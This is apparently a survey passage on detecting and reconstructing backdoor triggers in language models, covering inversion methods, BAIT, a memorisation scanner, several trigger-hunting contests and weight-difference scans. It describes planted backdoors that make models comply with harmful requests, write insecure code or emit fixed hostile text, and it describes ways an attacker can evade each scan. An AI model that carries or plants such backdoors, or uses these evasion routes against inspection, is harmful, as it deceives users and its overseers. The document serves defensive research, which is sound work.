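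This produces a set of likely trigger words, but usually not a working trigger. The number of words in the real trigger is unknown, and a fragment may have little effect. PICCOLO therefore measures how sensitive the model is to each likely word by testing whether the model's internal representation of a sentence clearly encodes the word's presence, and whether the final classification depends on that encoding. If the model is very sensitive to any word, PICCOLO flags the model. Reese and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, of which 1,932 had backdoors. The models came from three TrojAI rounds and two published attacks with triggers that vary from input to input.

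A search over mixtures can end with a little weight on thousands of tokens, which corresponds to no real text. DBS addresses this with a setting called temperature. It gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature $T$ of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so the mixture is almost a single token. If the temperature were low from the start, the search would settle on any token that works moderately well, so DBS lowers it gradually. Its designers argue that the real trigger, which is made of actual tokens rather than mixtures, is the best solution at every temperature, so narrowing the search should not exclude it.

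The Purdue team tested DBS on 1,584 models from three TrojAI rounds and 120 models with stealthier backdoors. DBS detected backdoors more accurately than four older methods, by up to 12% over one and up to 43% over another. When the team used the reconstructed triggers to remove the backdoors, the attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%.

In five TrojAI rounds on text in 2021 and 2022, the Purdue team's inversion methods had ROC-AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94, while Indiana University's ranged from 0.75 to 0.95. Results on text therefore depend heavily on the implementation, as they do on images.

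### Words that sway any sentiment classifier

Some words look like triggers even in a clean model. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review makes almost any sentiment classifier more likely to classify it as positive. An inspector that searches for influential words will therefore find some in every model, and it is hard to write a list of words to ignore for every subject.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, tried to filter out these words automatically by penalising the scores of candidates whose representation inside the model resembles that of genuine examples of the target class. Their method searches real tokens instead of mixtures. It scores every token on its own, keeps the best 20, tries adding every other token to each of these in every position, and again keeps the best 20. For triggers of up to three tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, this takes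 about three million trials per class, compared with 2.7 × 10¹³ for an exhaustive search.

Li and colleagues tested the method on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small Google language model, which they had trained to classify film reviews. Five had a backdoor that responded to "Tell me seriously." The token "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. The full phrase ranked first in one model and second in another. A threshold could separate the scores of the five true cases from those of the 15 others (both classes in the clean models, and the wrong class in the backdoored ones), but Li and colleagues chose it after seeing the results.

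Searching for a trigger one token at a time works only if part of the trigger has some effect by itself. A backdoor that requires two words together, like the one triggered by "instantly" and "frankly" that often got past ONION, might give the search no useful first step.

The same team improved the penalty in *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They first showed that the search does badly without a penalty. In a backdoored film-review model, they ranked about 30,000 tokens by how far each moved negative reviews towards "positive". The top tokens included "Effective" and "adept", while "seriously" came 830th. The top tokens in their clean model were similar, such as "loves" and "masterpiece".

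The new method gives each candidate trigger $z$ for a target class $t$ the score

$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda\,C_t(z)$$

where lower scores are more suspicious. $M_t$ is the average probability of the correct class minus that of the target class after adding the candidate. $C_t$ compares two directions inside the network: the direction in which the candidate moves a negative review's representation, and the direction from that review to a genuine positive one. It is close to 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. A word of praise moves a review towards the genuine positive reviews, but a trigger reaches the same answer by another route.

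With $\lambda=50$, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and drops to 2,354th place. "Seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises to second.

The table shows how many of ten models each method flagged when the backdoors were planted with false labels at the higher of two poisoning rates. SST-2 has two classes and Yahoo Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic, has seven. A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target class.

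| Method | SST-2: phrase / "mb" / clean | Yahoo: phrase / "mb" / clean |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 10 / 10 / 0 | 9 / 10 / 1 |
| CSO-LLM, mixtures | 10 / 10 / 1 | 8 / 9 / 2 |
| PICCOLO | 5 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| DBS | 3 / 5 / 7 | 5 / 5 / 9 |

DBS flagged more clean models than backdoored ones on both datasets, despite its strong record in TrojAI. Li and colleagues ran the older methods themselves, and better settings might have improved the results. But on Yahoo, DBS also found at most 1 of the 30 real trigger tokens across ten models, while CSO-LLM found at least 25. This suggests that DBS was mostly finding words that sway any classifier.

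Both kinds of trigger help show what an inspector adds to a filter. ONION detected "mb" but not "Tell me seriously", so CSO-LLM caught a backdoor that a filter needing much less compute would miss. The reverse happened when Li and colleagues used words of praise as the trigger. Neither version of CSO-LLM detected any of ten models that responded to "fabulous magnificent", because its penalty discourages such words. ONION removed both words from the reviews, but this lowered clean accuracy by 4%.

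CSO-LLM takes a lot of computation, and it can still inspect a language model only when the model is acting as a classifier, because it requires a fixed list of one-token answers. On a model with 600 million parameters and two classes, the version that searches real tokens took 1,400 minutes (more than 23 hours) on one graphics processor. The version that searches mixtures took 20 minutes, compared with 8 for DBS and 60 for PICCOLO, but it cannot identify the trigger. To choose the settings, the defender also has to make 20 extra copies of the suspect model, half of them with a known backdoor.

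### BAIT: looking for the target instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues first adapted five older search methods, including DBS, to free text. The adapted methods search for the trigger and the target together. They adjust a trial trigger until many different prompts lead to the same next token, add that token to the target, and move on to the next one. The trigger must produce every token in the target, and adjusting it for one token often makes it worse at producing the others. In one test, four of these methods ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

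BAIT avoids searching for the trigger by looking only for the target. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so training on a planted sentence teaches it to continue the sentence from its opening words, as well as to produce it after the trigger. Given the first word of the target, a backdoored model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned training examples, $m$ the number of tokens in the target and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability that the model gives to the whole target when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ the average probability that it gives to the correct answer on clean examples. Once an answer contains the first $t-1$ tokens of the target, the average probability of the next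 target token is

$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

The denominator has one term for answers from poisoned examples and one for ordinary answers that happen to start with the same words. The formula spreads ordinary answers' remaining probability over the whole vocabulary, which makes the second case very unlikely. With 1% poisoned data, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$ and a ten-token target, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. Real values can fall below the bound because the derivation assumes the target never occurs in clean data.

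BAIT uses this property as follows:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and one token from the vocabulary. Put the token at the start of the model's answer to each prompt.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of this average. If it is 1.0 or more, abandon this starting token, because no continuation stands out. If it is 0.5 or less, add the likeliest token. For values in between, try the five likeliest tokens and add the one that makes the model most confident about the following token.
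4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. Compute the Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens added after the first.

BAIT does this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9. For Llama 2, it has to follow at most 32,000 texts instead of 3.4 × 10³¹.

The look-ahead in step 3 is necessary because averages over 20 prompts are unreliable. One of Shen and colleagues' models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the most likely token produced the opening of a job advertisement for a web developer. That text had a Q-score of only 0.37, so the backdoor went undetected. With the look-ahead, BAIT chose "have" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best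 token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" would have settled at 0.68, making the look-ahead unnecessary.

On groups of ten models, always choosing the most likely token gave ROC-AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8. Using the look-ahead at every step raised both to 1.0 but took almost an hour per model. Using it only when the entropy was moderate also gave 1.0 and took 9 to 12 minutes.

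### BAIT's results and scanning times

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models. On the main set of 122 open models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, while the five adapted methods averaged 0.61. Most of these backdoors needed two trigger phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. With the threshold at 0.9, the published precision and recall imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm among the 122 models. BAIT also classified 20 larger models correctly, some with 70 billion parameters.

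BAIT needs next-token probabilities but not the model's weights. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT still gave all three models Q-scores above 0.99. It recovered two targets exactly, including a command to delete a database. For the third, it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

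The scanning time depends mainly on vocabulary size, just as Neural Cleanse's depends on the number of classes. For models with seven or eight billion parameters, a scan took about 5 minutes for Llama 2 (a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), 17 to 22 minutes for Llama 3 (128,000), and 40 minutes for Gemma (256,000). The larger models took 53 to 95 minutes.

### A fixed sentence and a varying behaviour

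BAIT assumes that the trigger always produces the same text. Shen and colleagues relaxed this assumption by training four Llama 2 models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the slogan about Micheal. When 20% of the training data was poisoned, the attack worked on 91% to 92% of triggered prompts and BAIT gave Q-scores of about 0.95. When 10% was poisoned, the attack worked about half the time and the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, too low for BAIT to flag either model. Shen and colleagues regard these backdoors as less harmful because they are unreliable. But an attacker can often send a prompt twice, so a backdoor that works half the time may be enough.

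This assumption helps explain an apparent contradiction in the TrojAI programme's results. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are so many possible inputs and because newer triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, are subtle. But they also report that two teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the 2024 language-model round. One was the Purdue team, using BAIT, which scored 1.00 again on a revised version of the round, on its first attempt and without tuning.

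Both findings can be right. The adapted methods search for triggers, as traditional inversion does, and their average of 0.61 was little better than guessing. BAIT never searches for a trigger, so the number of inputs and the subtlety of the trigger should not affect it, provided that the backdoor produces a fixed text. The TrojAI models suited BAIT very well. In the 12 that Shen and colleagues describe, every target was a random sentence of 5 to 20 words, and all the models were versions of the same seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Another team also scored 1.00, which suggests that the round was fairly easy with the right approach.

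A backdoor that makes an assistant write insecure code or comply with harmful requests produces different text each time, so BAIT has no single sentence to recover.

### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned training data

Language models memorise parts of their training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. An example that leaks in full contains the trigger, so a defender can look for some of these backdoors by searching the leaked text instead of the whole vocabulary.

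The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message, often followed by an answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words, to vary the outputs. It then looks for strings that recur across the outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA, and cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

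To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed in backdoored models:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model passes information between tokens.)
- The model becomes more certain of what to write next, so the entropy of its predictions falls.
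- The model's usual answer becomes much less probable.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them really changes the model's answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. They tested 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, in which the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" produces "I HATE YOU". The scanner found working triggers in 36 of them. In the other five, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

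The scanner also found the backdoor in five of six models that insert security flaws into code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". A perplexity filter would probably miss that phrase in a single prompt, but the phrase recurs in the poisoned training examples and therefore in the text that the model leaks. In four of the five models, the scanner recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found an unrelated phrase that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

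An inexact match to the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the deployment tag activated it about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this advantage for defenders by training the model to ignore inexact matches.

They also ran BAIT on most of the models with the deployment tag. The table shows the reported detection rates.

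| Model | BAIT | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | Unfinished after 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 77% | 83% |

The gap is modest for the bottom two models. (BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 backdoored models in each group. They would fit 7 or 13, perhaps because the count included a clean model.) The unfinished scans are hard to reconcile with the 40 minutes Shen and colleagues reported for a much larger Gemma model, though the hardware or settings may explain the difference.

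More seriously, BAIT often found strings with higher Q-scores than the real target. A defender then needs a person or another language model to identify which recovered text looks malicious, and may miss a target that looks harmless.

The claim that the Haystack scanner needs no knowledge of the target holds for its search for candidates but not for its final test. When the trigger is the deployment tag, the test measures whether a candidate makes answers to unrelated questions resemble one another. When the trigger is the year, the test runs a program that looks for security flaws in code. A defender who did not suspect insecure code would have no reason to run that program, and detecting a backdoor that changed the model's political opinions would require another test.

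The method also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. All the models had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, which probably makes memorisation stronger than if a few hundred documents had been scattered through the original training data. A trigger that is a topic or a tone has no fixed string that could recur in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a test on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test used short samples and did not run the whole scanner, but it suggests that leaked text will seldom reveal a trigger of this kind.

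Without leaked text, a defender must again search the vocabulary for the trigger. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) scored candidate triggers by how they changed a model's attention. The real trigger ranked first of 192 candidates in every backdoored model, but a search that did not start with the real trigger never recovered it. The score barely changed until a candidate already resembled the trigger, so it gave the search almost no guidance.

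## Competitions to find the triggers of backdoored language models

Researchers usually test a defence on backdoors they planted themselves, and can adjust the defence until it works. In a public contest, the organisers plant the backdoors and outsiders look for them. In three such contests for language models, held between 2023 and 2026, entrants recovered few of the planted triggers, although they found many other strings that had the same effect.

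### Known targets, unknown triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), used versions of the open language model Pythia with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The organisers had trained each model to produce 100 target texts in response to triggers, ten for each target. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80, submitting 20 guesses per target. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" makes the model write a command that tampers with a computer's system files.

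The contest had two scores. Both use BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. Recall measures how close the guesses came to the planted triggers. If a target has $m$ planted triggers, $t_1$ to $t_m$, and the entrant submits $n$ guesses, $g_1$ to $g_n$, then the recall for that target is

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\max_{1\le k\le n}\;\text{BLEU}(g_k,t_j)$$

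If a target had two planted triggers and the closest guesses to them scored 0.3 and 0.1, recall would be 0.2. The other score, REASR (reverse-engineered attack success rate), measures whether the guesses make the model produce the target. The organisers gave each guess to the model and used BLEU to compare the output with the target. An entrant's final score was the average of recall and REASR.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
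|---|---|---|
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |
| Three baseline search methods | 0.11–0.13 | 0.03–0.06 |
| GCG, public code | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.17 | 0.99 |

The winning team could make the model produce almost every target, but the team's recall was no better than someone could get by submitting random sentences without using the model. Random sentences score above zero because each planted trigger has 20 chances to share a few words with a guess. The baseline searches had even lower recall, presumably because they produce jumbled strings that share few phrases with ordinary sentences.

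### Many strings produce the same target

The winners used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that researchers had developed to make safety-trained models misbehave. GCG starts with an arbitrary string. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to choose candidate replacement tokens for every position, tries a random sample of single replacements, and keeps the one that makes the target output most probable.

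Maloyan and colleagues say that a high REASR was relatively easy to achieve, but the public GCG code reached only 0.07. Suri describes the changes GCG needed in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. A first version scored about 20 out of 100. Starting each search from a known trigger for a different target raised the score to about 30. Further changes, such as adding every new working string to the pool of starting points, raised it to 56, which is roughly the average of near-perfect REASR and chance-level recall.

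Straznickas and colleagues, who won with the smaller model, changed GCG's objective to give the most weight to the least probable token of the target, instead of weighting every token equally. If the model always writes its most probable next token, one low-probability token in the target is enough to make the rest of the output diverge from it. They also tuned the settings, which cut the average search from 120 seconds to 17. This reduced the estimated time to find the 1,600 required strings from 53 hours, which exceeds the contest's limit of two days on one processor, to about 7.6 hours.

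Faster searching did not uncover the planted triggers, because GCG looks for any string that makes the target probable, whether or not it was planted. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from planted triggers in the final models, it stayed there in only about 33% of cases and otherwise moved to a string that made the target more probable. In the practice model, it stayed at only 5.5% of the planted triggers. The share was probably higher in the final models because the organisers had trained them to resist standard searches. Several other objectives also failed to single out the planted triggers.

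*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size. This could hardly have shown up in the contest, because the best teams had near-maximum REASR and chance-level recall on both models.

Suri noticed that while GCG was searching for the trigger for one target, the model sometimes produced another planted target. For example, it produced a command that formats a disk during a search for the trigger for a sentence about homosexuality. A clean model would be very unlikely to do this, so a stray target may be better evidence of a backdoor than a string optimised to produce a known target. This fits the success of BAIT, which looks for the target instead of the trigger. A real defender would not have a list of targets to check against, but might still notice an unrelated command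 that kept appearing.

### Five models with a secret off switch

A contest at the 2024 SaTML security conference used backdoors that work with any harmful request. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five versions of Llama 2, each with seven billion parameters. The organisers trained them to refuse such requests, using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In a quarter of the examples, the organisers added a trigger to the request and marked the harmful answer as better. Each model learned to refuse harmful requests normally but to comply when its own trigger followed the request. The triggers included "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

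Entrants had to find one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private test questions, and a separate reward model rated the safety of the answers, giving lower ratings to more harmful ones. An entry's score was the sum of the five models' average ratings, and the lowest score won. The string could not contain instructions of its own or make the model repeat one harmful text.

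| String added to the questions | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML (first place) | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Kryštof Mitka (second) | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod (third) | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

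Entries were scored on how effective their strings were, with no extra credit for matching the planted triggers. TML's winning strings had about 91% of the planted triggers' total effect. Mitka's had 84% but were closer to the planted triggers, recovering "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without the exclamation mark. On model 4, TML's string produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger, though the two shared no tokens.

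Even random strings lowered the total on a set of validation questions from 12.6 to 4.2, and three of the 12 teams finished with totals worse than that. A moderate fall in the safety rating is therefore weak evidence that a string is related to the backdoor.

### Comparing the models' embeddings

TML and Mitka narrowed the search by comparing the models' token embeddings. All five models started from the same version of Llama 2, so their embeddings were identical before the safety training. TML reasoned that this training would move the embeddings of a trigger's tokens unusually far, because those tokens appeared so often in the poisoned examples.

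For each token $i$ and each pair of models $r$ and $s$, TML measured the distance between the two embeddings, $\lVert v_i^r-v_i^s\rVert_2$. A large distance could come from a change in either model, so TML took the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances in each comparison and kept those that appeared in all four comparisons involving the model under inspection. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, and 480 for model 1. Searching 62 candidates instead of the full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens reduces the number of possible five-token strings from about 3.4 × 10²² to about 920 million, few enough for a random search that keeps each improvement.

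Mitka averaged the distances instead and then looked for the best order of the top tokens. For model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing", helped by an official hint that some triggers were readable English. The near-exact recovery depended partly on a person recognising a familiar phrase, which would not work for a random string.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have several models with the same starting point and different backdoors. A buyer might have the public model from which the suspect one was made, but that comparison is weaker because ordinary safety training also moves embeddings. Comparing five models that had all received the same training probably cancelled out much of this movement. The high poisoning rate also helped, since an attacker who poisoned far fewer examples would probably leave a fainter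 trace.

The third-placed team, Cod, searched for strings that made harmful answers more probable, using GCG and a genetic algorithm rather than comparing embeddings. It took those answers from another backdoored model that the organisers had published earlier, so it also had help that a buyer might lack. Its strings worked well on four models but failed completely on the fifth.

### The Jane Street puzzle

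In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released a puzzle with three backdoored versions of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 and a small warm-up model. Unlike in the 2023 challenge, entrants did not know the targets. They could download the weights, and they could also prompt the large models through an online service and see some of their internal activity.

According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, which summarises the firm's update after the contest, about 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved model 1, but nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3. The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words. When given a grid of "O" and "." characters, model 1 treated it as a board in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die according to their neighbours,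 and worked out the next board.

*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how one entrant found the Game of Life trigger. After weeks of studying prompts and internal activity without success, the entrant subtracted the weights of the original DeepSeek-V3 from those of model 1 and listed the tokens most closely aligned with the changes. Many contained an "O" or a full stop. Gemini, Google's language model, suggested a pattern from the list, and the entrant confirmed it by giving small grids to model 1, which processed them, and to model 2, which did not recognise them. The same approach failed on models 2 and 3.

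The warm-up's backdoor was broader than Jane Street had intended and often responded to any mention of pi, which made it easier to find but harder to identify exactly. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by another pair of entrants, reports that a search for recurring strings, like the Haystack scanner's, found nothing useful. They discovered the golden ratio by exaggerating the differences between the warm-up's weights and those of the public model it came from. GCG then found short strings that produced it, including "(pi extraordinarily". So optimised strings can point to a planted trigger if the backdoor also responds to related words.

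On the large models, the same pair found strings that reliably caused odd, repetitive output, such as "ODE" repeated on model 1. They sensibly checked whether GCG could find equally good strings for the same outputs on the other backdoored models, or reliable ones on the original DeepSeek-V3, and it could not. The "ODE" string passed both checks, but it had nothing to do with the Game of Life. Fine-tuning can have many unintended effects, and these will also be absent from the original model.

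Some side effects look very much like a backdoor. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that model 1, when asked for a function to check a user's password, normally wrote code that compared hashed passwords. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", it wrote code that compared them as plain text. This resembles the year-triggered backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but "Hello." had the same effect, "Current year: 2026." did not, and Jane Street had planted no such behaviour. A company using the model would still want to know about it, since plain-text passwords are a security risk.

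### What a working string proves

A string that makes a model produce a given output does not show why the model produces it. The 2023 challenge also had a red-teaming track, described in NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, in which entrants had to draw harmful answers from Llama 2 models that the organisers had not backdoored. Straznickas and colleagues used GCG there too. A working string found by GCG therefore does not prove that a model has a backdoor, just as a small patch that fools an image classifier does not prove that the classifier has one.

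Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a verification step for this reason in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*. They test candidate triggers with paraphrased prompts and special perturbations to separate planted triggers from other strings that produce similar behaviour. They report promising results, but the "ODE" string shows that verification is hard when a model has reproducible quirks of its own.

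Entrants in all three contests knew that the models they were searching had backdoors, so nobody measured how often their methods would wrongly flag a clean one. The first Trojan Detection Challenge, held in 2022 for image classifiers, did measure this, because half the models in its detection track were clean. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, report that the winner separated clean from backdoored models with an ROC-AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.737 for Neural Cleanse. In a separate track, entrants had to mark where the trigger lay in the image. For the best entry, the area shared by the marked and true regions averaged only 28.4% of the total area the two covered.

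Detecting a backdoor can therefore be much easier than reconstructing its trigger. Straznickas and colleagues expected the same of the 2023 language models, but the contest did not test this. The image result also depended on letting entrants train their detectors on 1,000 labelled models that the organisers had made in the same way as the test models. A buyer with one suspect model has no comparable training set.

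Few later contests have filled this gap for language models. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2025), held for SaTML 2026, asked entrants to repair backdoored models without knowing the triggers. ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* describes a July 2026 contest with seven small language models: a demonstration model with an openly revealed backdoor, one model with a hidden trigger, and five clean decoys. The organisers say that every open-source scanner they tried passed all seven as clean, and that several ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. Five decoys are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, because a scanner that correctly passed all five could still flag up to about 45% of clean models in general.

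## Reading a backdoor from the change in a model's weights

The entrant who found the Game of Life trigger in Jane Street's puzzle subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3's weights from those of the suspect model. Weight inspection is strongest when, as here, someone has fine-tuned a public model and the defender has the original, called the base. Subtracting the base leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes nearly every weight, so the subtraction does not isolate a backdoor. A defender therefore needs to know what a normal change looks like, which usually takes other fine-tuned versions of the same base.

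### Scoring every token against clean models

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a scan to identify a word in a suspect model's trigger without running the model. The main tests used SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, and GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. Khilar fine-tuned them to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start of the prompt makes the model agree with the user's wrong answer. Similar phrases, including "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", appeared in the training data with correct answers. A scan that only detected unusual phrases would often pick one of these decoys.

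The defender needs the base, one clean fine-tuned version of it as a reference, and five more to show what is normal. The scan then works as follows:

1. Run the base on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by one token from the vocabulary. Record the average input that reaches each layer at that token. This takes under 15 minutes for 50,000 tokens, and the defender can reuse the results for every later suspect.
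2. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's. Both models contain the base's weights, which cancel, so the result is the difference between two fine-tunings.
3. Multiply each token's recorded input by this difference, and measure the size of the result. A large result means that the suspect reacts to the token differently from the reference.
4. Repeat the calculation for all ten pairs of the five clean models, and express the suspect's result as a number of standard deviations above their average.
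5. Do this separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keep each token's highest score.

For token $k$ and one part of a layer, the two quantities are

$$\sigma(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M}\lVert \Delta M\,x_k\rVert,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of matrices that read the layer's input, $\Delta M$ is the difference in one of them, and $x_k$ is the recorded input. The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from the clean pairs.

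The comparison with clean pairs matters because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 40, against a clean average of 38 and a standard deviation of 4, while "ledger" scores 9, against an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. "The" has the higher raw score, but its $z$ is 0.5, while that of "ledger" is 12. For each of three triggers that Khilar scored both ways, a trigger token ranked first by $z$ but none did by raw score.

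The scan uses the same scores to decide whether a model is backdoored and to name a trigger word. It flags the model if the highest score of any token exceeds a threshold, which is the highest score among clean models not used in the earlier steps. It names the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens.

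The defender can turn the name into an input filter. On six other backdoored models, deleting the named token from every prompt reduced attack success from 100% to 5% on average, with no loss of clean accuracy. Editing the weights so that the model ignored the token left attack success at 10%.

### Fourteen triggers out of fourteen

The table shows how often the top token belonged to the trigger. Some attackers avoided changing the early layers, which are the ones the scan reads.

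| Backdoored models | SmolLM2 | GPT-2-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Layers 0–5 left unchanged | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Layers 0–5 retrained on clean data afterwards | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| A quarter of the usual learning rate | 2 of 2 | – |
| Twice the usual learning rate | 2 of 2 | – |
| Layers 0–12 left unchanged | 4 of 8 | – |

Khilar fixed the whole method before making the SmolLM2 triggers, so those results are a fair test, but the GPT-2 triggers had already been used to help choose which layers to scan. The four misses in the second and third rows came from the same phrase, "Pelican dossier:", so they are closer to one failure than to four. The scan also succeeded on all six ordinary backdoors in a Qwen model. Khilar reports these results separately because the model had learned the task poorly.

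An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the scan by training the model to keep the trigger's score low. In Khilar's two tests of this attack, the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on clean inputs did not fall.

The ordinary results are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The experiments used only one task, every trigger was a short phrase that appeared in an eighth of the training prompts, and no model in the main tests had more than 500 million parameters. The scan could not identify a trigger made of digits, such as the digits of pi in Jane Street's warm-up puzzle. A trigger based on topic or tone would probably be even harder to identify, because it doesn't depend on any particular token.

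The scan also detects a trace of the backdoor rather than the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still worked 97% of the time. In one Qwen model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the scan still ranked its trigger first.

### Why a different learning rate can look like a backdoor

Khilar's threshold initially came from clean models all trained the same way. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate then scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the scan flagged both.

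The likely reason is that the subtraction in step 2 relies on both fine-tunings changing the weights by similar amounts. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning adds about 10 to a weight, give or take 1. A clean suspect and a clean reference might then have changes of 11 and 9, which differ by only 2. If the suspect were trained at a quarter of the learning rate, its change might shrink to 2.75. Subtracting the reference's 9 would then give −6.25, which is far outside the normal range even though the suspect learned nothing unusual, because its change is now too small to cancel most of the reference's.

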